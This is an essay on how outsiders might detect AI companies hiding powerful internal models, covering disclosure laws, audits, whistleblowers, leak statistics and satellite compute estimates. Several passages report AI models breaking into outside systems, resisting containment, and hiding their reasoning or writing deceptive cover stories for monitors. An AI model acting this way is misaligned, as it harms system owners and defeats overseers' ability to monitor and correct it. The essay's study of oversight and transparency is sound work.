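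The definition of a reportable incident almost certainly did not cover either event. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model, but only where someone is hurt or killed. It also covers catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Entering a statistics website fits none of these. A lawyer might argue that the Hugging Face attack falls under the deception category, but would have to show both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. In any case, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australian agency or Hugging Face.

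The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company faces no penalty for detecting one late, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. A developer that monitors its models poorly will also discover fewer incidents, and so have fewer to report, than one that monitors them carefully.

The compute threshold may leave an even larger gap. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, so a developer with more efficient training methods could build a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model, and if the developer kept it internal, the quarterly summaries would not have to cover it either. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition by January 2027, and the threshold seems the obvious place to start.

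### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 and finds that RAISE's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the confidential quarterly summaries. RAISE sets a shorter deadline for ordinary incident reports, at 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register and relies on officials to work out which companies are covered.

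The register lists the companies but not their models. RAISE also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it might not cover an internal model that a company trains and runs entirely in other states.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

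### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but it must also protect trade secrets, and Article 78 requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

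This is close to the first section's invented case of a regulator who asks whether a company has trained any model above a certain size. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model the company never sells, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Kwon and Casper think most working internal models are covered anyway. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3, a provider can put a system into service for its own use. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

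That reading is persuasive, but its boundaries remain untested, and recitals only help to interpret a law.

Kwon and Casper point out that even if the duty applies, the Commission would learn little about an internal model. A company must submit detailed reports on capabilities and test results when it places a model on the market. Until then, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

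| Law | Who learns of an internal model | What may be withheld | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Everything from the public; underlying test data from the office | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations, if the developer is large |
| New York RAISE | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Underlying test data | Yes, if it has a link to New York |
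| EU AI Act | European Commission | Trade secrets from the public; most test results from the Commission | Probably, above 10²⁵ operations |

### Why regulators may still not know

One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper identify is scope. Both state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company can classify months of daily use as an experiment and skip the review.

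Timing can also leave gaps in disclosure. A company can assess an internal model in January, then retrain it on its own code and give it new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to report under the company's own criteria, even though together they produce a much more capable system.

The most serious gap is that regulators need facts about a model's compute and use to show that the law covers it, but often they can demand those facts only from a company already known to be covered. A proposed federal law would let the Energy Department request code, training data and even weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Companies that do report send summaries, and neither state law gives officials an independent way to check them.

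Internal deployment can produce signals outside the company, so Kwon and Casper go a little too far when they write that it generates none. Hugging Face got one when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, but a regulator can hardly rely on such accidents.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each in public documents and in private reports under the new laws. Information about usage may be the most valuable to a regulator, because a slightly better model matters far more if thousands of copies are doing research than if ten employees are trying it out.

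Companies can also disclose internal models voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic published the report in August, and it described the company's models as of 15 July, so the public learned of Model 2 about a month after that date. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release the model and had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

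### Omissions and half-truths in securities law

Investors are also entitled to some facts, and American courts have a fairly exact rule about silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened that business, and the company had not discussed it in its public filings. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%, and an investor sued.

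The Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading investors, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. In the Court's analogy, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

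An AI company is therefore fairly safe from this kind of lawsuit if it says nothing to shareholders about a powerful internal model, but not if it tells them that its public model is the limit of its technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce its disclosure rules against pure omissions.

A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter standard. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable if its registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to include. Investors can therefore sometimes sue over an omission from a prospectus when they could not sue over the same omission from a later quarterly report.

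### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is subject to that standard. Its cover states that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy, so its value as evidence comes from the penalties for getting it wrong.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports a warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. These passages are very weak evidence of a hidden danger, because lawyers list every risk they can think of and Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years.

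The passage on the business plan is more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Investors therefore know that internal use of models is central to the company, even if they don't know how far that work has progressed. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

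A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent, on roughly this ground. Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data, and Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Anthropic would be doing something equivalent if it warned that its models might one day break into other people's systems but had not disclosed that they already had. But Anthropic had described such break-ins publicly before it filed, and it had disclosed Model 2 in August.

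Some readers of the prospectus raised a small false alarm, claiming that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results, which were weaker than its earlier growth. Mowshowitz replied that the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing, too soon to prepare full statements to the required standard, and that he expected them in the next amendment. Almost any honest company filing on that date would have left the results out.

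### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

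The subpoenas are little evidence of whether either company concealed anything, since both had already disclosed serious incidents and an agency might well investigate those anyway. They matter mainly because a company that receives one must produce the requested records or openly contest the demand. Without a subpoena, a company can usually keep an internal incident record to itself. Hiding the record after a subpoena would be concealment from a body entitled to it.

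### Confidential audit

Companies object that disclosure helps rivals copy their methods and shows attackers what to steal. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator or auditor who keeps the details private. Having more readers makes a leak more likely, but a summary of test results, without weights or training methods, would be of limited use to a thief.

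METR has done the most to try this out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement is valuable because readers learn whether the evidence they can't see would have changed the result.

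An audit can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating research. METR then updated its review, anticipating Anthropic's revisions to the report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

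The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had therefore made the company look better, whatever the reason for them. This comes closer to concealment than anything in the prospectus. But Anthropic gave the reviewers those examples and let them publish their unflattering conclusion. It had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and it prompted only minor changes.

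The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments but can't easily find facts the company left out of both versions.

Access then improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

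METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can weigh that disagreement, but they have to take much of METR's argument on trust.

An audit that finds no concealment should be more reassuring when the auditor has more access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of concealment is 5% before the audit, and that an auditor with wide access would flag 60% of concealing companies and 10% of honest ones. If the auditor doesn't flag the company, the probability falls to about 2.3%. If an auditor who reads only the company's own report would flag 15% of concealing companies and 10% of honest ones, and doesn't flag this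 one, the probability falls only to about 4.7%.

Audits can also uncover what a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering records for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. Nobody had been hiding the January incident, but it might have stayed unknown without the audit.

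*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly with AI companies to criticise them. It does not resolve the problem of authority, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it just when it has something to hide. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be harder to cancel, though their value will depend on who performs them and what the auditors are allowed to see.

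## Leaks, whistleblowers and changes in staff or publishing

Employees may have seen things that a company does not agree to show an auditor. In the older cases, people with direct knowledge exposed Biopreparat and Theranos after other evidence had been largely inconclusive. The leading AI companies have thousands of staff, many of whom change employers, talk to journalists and argue about their work online. Those who spoke out in 2026 talked mostly about danger and said very little about concealment.

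### Anonymous warnings

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is the broadest account from inside the laboratories. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees doubt that anyone could release them safely. The models had reportedly proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

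Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed this in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they make it very unlikely that one person invented it, as the informant Curveball invented Iraq's mobile laboratories. But they are not two dozen independent observations, because colleagues hear about the same test results in the same meetings, and someone can be familiar with a debate about a model without having used it. It would help to know how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves.

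The story also contains no measurements. "Far more powerful" could describe a model half a year ahead of the public one, or one that is only slightly better at office work but has started to solve famous problems. "Difficult to contain" could mean that a model got out of its test environment once in ten thousand attempts or in half of them. To check the claim, an outsider would need at least one named test, with the internal and public models' scores on it.

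Anthropic had disclosed a little of this information in August about its unreleased Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, but the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. That sounds milder than what the anonymous sources described in November, though they may have been talking about newer models.

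Company leaders had also said much of this openly. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its own safety framework. Around the same time, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees. The anonymous sources mainly add how many employees are worried, and that some fear executives will put profits first. None of this is an allegation of concealment, but it would become one if, for example, a company had assured a regulator that it could rely on its models' written reasoning while its own researchers were finding cover stories in it.

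Some smaller leaks in 2026 turned out to be right. Reports of a powerful unannounced Anthropic model circulated in late March, and on 7 April the company announced Mythos and offered it to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On 10 August Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every and does not work at a laboratory, as saying that researchers were privately alarmed because the problem of misbehaving agents was older and more widespread than they had first thought. This hearsay proved accurate. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

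These successes make leaks in general look more reliable than they are, because a leak counts as a success only if somebody could check it. A product's release shows whether the rumours about it were true, but a false rumour about a model that its developer never meant to sell can persist indefinitely.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

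Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic is not hiding his opinion of the danger, since he stated it publicly.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted laboratories to run like nuclear power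 plants or busy airports, with layers of backup against human error. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

So both men alleged poor safety, and neither is reported to have alleged concealment. Robinson's silence is weak evidence that OpenAI did not make him leave a serious danger out of those 12 reports. He knew what was left out, and his essay about why he resigned was the obvious place to mention it, but he may still owe the company confidentiality. His silence is not evidence about models that never had a launch report.

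Coxon's warning looks somewhat different since November and December, when OpenAI and Anthropic published data showing that their pretraining loss had fallen faster in 2026. As a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, he had presumably seen the company's loss curve. His resignation may therefore have conveyed information he was not free to state, although nobody outside the company could have worked it out in September.

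Safety researchers also leave often, which weakens any single departure as a clue. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* describes several departures within one week earlier in 2026, including that of Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's work on AGI safety, besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of its "superalignment" team. If safety researchers resign every year both from companies that are hiding something and from those that are merely in a hurry, one more resignation has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

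Leike's exit in May 2024 was more useful than most because he contradicted a specific promise, which can be checked against records in a way that a complaint about a broken culture can't. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the superalignment team. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recounts that Leike described the team as "struggling for compute" in its last months. If the team never got its share, the public had a false impression of how much computing power OpenAI was devoting to the team's work, and the company's allocation records would show it.

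### What employees are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Vox reported that month that the agreement also barred them from revealing its existence, and that people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back such equity from anyone. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise, except where the promise was mutual.

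The ban on mentioning the agreement did more damage than the ban on criticism, because outsiders who didn't know that former employees had signed such an agreement might take their silence for contentment instead of discounting it. OpenAI's terms were a deep secret that affected how far people could trust that silence as evidence. Anyone who had found quiet departures reassuring before May 2024 should have reconsidered them afterwards.

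In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who criticize them over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

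Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe, and report, that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The employee does not have to show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

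The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, so the Act does not reduce the risk taken by the people in Mills's story.

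Other laws protect particular kinds of disclosure. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to start covering breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. American securities rules bar any company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone going to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Staff at publicly traded companies are also protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public in November.

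Better legal channels for whistleblowers could leave the public with less information, at least for a while. An employee who would once have called a reporter may now write to the attorney general, who keeps the report confidential. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must issue yearly anonymised summaries of these reports, which may give outsiders their first idea of how often insiders make them.

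Dismissals are harder to interpret than resignations, because a company would dismiss someone for leaking a training method as well as for leaking an embarrassing test result. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny, which adds that TechCrunch's article on Robinson's resignation did not report any connection to the dismissals. Knowing whether the information went to a rival or to a regulator would help much more than knowing about the dismissals alone.

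### How long a shared secret lasts

People often argue that a large secret must come out because so many employees know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, turned this intuition into a formula, mainly to test claims such as a faked moon landing:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that an insider has exposed the secret, deliberately or by accident, within t years. N is the number of people who know it, which this version holds constant, and p is each person's probability of exposing it in a given year. The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes the secret is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats that figure as the average number of leaks per year, multiplies it by t, and uses the standard formula for rare, independent events to find the chance of at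 least one leak.

The result depends heavily on p, which Grimes estimated from three exposed American scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year to 245 in a million.

With 2,000 insiders, the lowest rate gives a 0.81% chance of a leak in any one year and an average of 0.041 leaks over five years, so L is 4%. The highest rate gives a 39% yearly chance and a five-year average of 1.9 leaks, so L is 86%. The table repeats the calculation for 50 insiders and for six months, which is closer to how long AI companies have been known to hold back a model.

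| People who know | Time | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 years | 4% | 86% |
| 50 | 5 years | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 6 months | 0.4% | 18% |
| 50 | 6 months | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The formula gives anything from 4% to 86% for the same secret, which is too wide a range to settle an argument about a real company. The estimates of p, the leak rate per person, are also weak. For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then spread that chance over everyone who might have known. For PRISM he used the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, though he accepted that far fewer probably knew. If only 300 knew, the leak rate was about 100 times his estimate.

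The choice of cases pushes the estimate the other way, because all three secrets came out. If, for each of these scandals, nine secrets of the same size and duration never leaked, the pooled leak rate would be a tenth of the rate estimated from the three exposed cases. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his generous head counts outweigh it. He may be right, but this can't be checked because nobody can count the secrets that never leaked.

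The formula also wrongly treats a yearly probability as a number of leaks, so its expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, however many people know the secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses essentially the same leak rate but counts in weeks, which makes the effect of this error visible. For a secret shared by 886,640 drug-company employees, the weekly version reaches a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks, whereas the yearly version would need about 160 weeks. Correcting the error makes no practical difference for 50 insiders, but for 2,000 insiders over five years it raises the highest estimate from 86% to 91%.

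Both papers also assume that a single leak ends the secret, so the formula leaves out whether the leak convinces anyone. Saddam's son-in-law told inspectors the truth about Iraq's weapons, but governments gave his account little weight. Rumours about GCHQ's cryptography circulated for 15 years before the agency confirmed them.

The comparison between rows holds despite the criticism. Whatever the true leak rate is, a secret that 2,000 people know is 14 to 40 times as likely to leak within five years as one that 50 people know.

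### Fewer people who need to know

If AI systems do most of the research, a project may need only 50 people. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that when a company first builds AGI, only a few siloed teams, the leadership and security staff will know what it can do. The essay's guess is that a frontier capability usually exists for roughly three to nine months before the company announces it. It expects leaders to lengthen that gap because they would fear public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. In 2018, Google employees exposed two projects that needed more than 50 people: Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.

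AI workers would also be easier to keep quiet than human ones. A company can record everything they write, erase their memories, and use other AI systems to watch the remaining human staff for signs of a leak. It could also move most researchers to ordinary products and let them believe that progress had slowed, which would avoid dismissals that might attract attention.

The essay also predicts that the leaders of such a project would bring in the White House early, so that the president would regard anyone who later blew the whistle as a traitor. The project would then have an official overseer, but Congress, the courts and the public would still not know about it.

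A lone whistleblower would also struggle to be convincing. A post announcing that AI has begun to improve itself would look much like the excited posts that appear every week. To prove the claim, the whistleblower would need logs, internal papers or samples of the system's work, which companies guard most closely. Anyone who wanted to discredit a true warning could publish many false ones alongside it.

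One reply is that companies have reason to boast because they need investors. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So far, companies have announced some of their automated research and kept some secret. A company could instead brief a few large investors in confidence, but that would increase the number of people who know.

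The AI Futures Project concedes that secrecy would be difficult if training AGI required learning from millions of users. A company that holds back its best model also lets rivals sell better models than the ones it releases, although it could support itself for some time with income from its weaker products.

Foreign intelligence services would probably find out about a concealed project. The essay predicts that China's government would, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This undermines the main excuse for secrecy but would do little to inform the public, because a spy service that learns a valuable secret has little reason to publish it. The need for hardware is a stronger reason to doubt that a project would stay hidden, since chips and power use leave traces even if no employee reports them.

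AI workers may also expose a developer's secret projects. The public learned of OpenAI's internal prototype in July because it broke into Hugging Face, without any human at OpenAI having decided to reveal it.

The argument is probably right about the direction of the effect but too confident about its size. Besides researchers, companies need people to run the data centres, pay the bills, guard the weights and talk to the government. Mills's story also suggests that many people still know what the internal models can do. If only 50 people knew, more than two dozen sources with real knowledge would be about half of them. A sudden shortage of such sources at companies still growing and announcing results would be a better warning than any single leak, though tighter security could also cause one.

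The AI Futures Project wants chief executives to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. It also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once models pass a set level, give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to models in internal use, and let employees criticise the company's safety case online without asking permission first. Letting employees criticise the safety case would take very little effort, and their silence would then be better evidence that they had no objections to it.

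### Papers that stop appearing

When no insiders talk, outsiders can still look at what researchers publish, as Flyorov did when he noticed the missing fission papers. AI companies have become more guarded about what they publish. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was delaying publication of "strategic" work on generative AI by six months.

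Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough measure of the trend. It scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the questions changed in 2025.

Counting papers would not be much better. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in October 2026 would make it look more open than ever, but they contain mathematics and don't explain how the company trained the model that wrote them. Delays are easier to detect than outright suppression. If a laboratory's new papers keep describing experiments on year-old models, somebody is probably holding the papers back, and an outsider can track the age of those models from year to year.

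All of this is about as likely under ordinary competition as under concealment, and a six-month delay is about what a company would choose to protect a lead.

The choice of subjects is more revealing. A company worried about rivals is likely to withhold its best methods but publish results that have little commercial value to them, whereas a company hiding a danger is likely to keep publishing clever methods while withholding unfavourable safety results. One former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the company had stopped work showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than a rival's. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, though the company said it had broadened that work. Both reports rely on insiders with grievances, and a company may dislike bad publicity without hiding anything others are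 entitled to know.

An interrupted series of measurements would be even better evidence. Suppose a laboratory publishes results from the same safety test for every model, the scores start to worsen, and the next report omits the test without explanation. If this happened at 20% of concealing companies and 4% of others (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 5, and a 5% probability of concealment would rise to about 21%. The 4% would include companies that dropped the test because every model had begun to pass it or because the models had learned to recognise it.

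When a researcher stops publishing and posting, the most likely explanation is a job at a company with stricter rules. A whole team may go quiet because it has left to found a start-up that has not launched yet. These silences would be worth following up if specialists who rarely work together, such as experts in training models, chip security and classified networks, left several employers within a few months and none of them named a new employer. Even then, the pattern would suggest only that a private project exists, and ordinary classified government work would explain it just as well.

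## Counting data centres, power and chips

An AI project that discloses nothing still needs buildings, electricity and chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses satellite images and public records to map large AI data centres and estimate how much compute each one holds. Its *Methodology* explains the procedure in enough detail for outsiders to repeat much of the arithmetic.

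### Finding a data centre

Most searches start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. A New York Times article, for example, alerted Epoch to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Knowing only the county, the researchers looked through satellite pictures for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. Some sites turn up by accident, as when Epoch came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park.

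A data centre resembles a warehouse from above, so Epoch looks for three features in combination. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends around the building or onto the roof, as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. The site also needs a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China the substation often has its own building, with only the cables showing.

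Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse. They can show when builders clear the land and put on the roof, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller.

Permits can provide some details that pictures don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power, but it is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. The company may also change its plans after it gets the permit.

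### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the amount of cooling on a building indicates how much power the equipment inside can use. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then give the power:

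IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

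One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these facts the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

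144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by just over half a percent. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be about 175 to 210 MW.

To get from power to chips, Epoch divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

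Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch combines the two into a single factor of 1.74. The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number at the end is the H100's peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. For example, a site with 174 MW of IT power, full of chips that each draw 1,000 watts and run 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would hold 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100e.

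Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre, so Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. A wrong guess can change the estimate more than miscounting a fan would. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), a Chinese data centre with 169 MW of IT power holds only 32,000 H100e, because it probably uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. A Huawei site with almost the same power holds an estimated 81,000 H100e.

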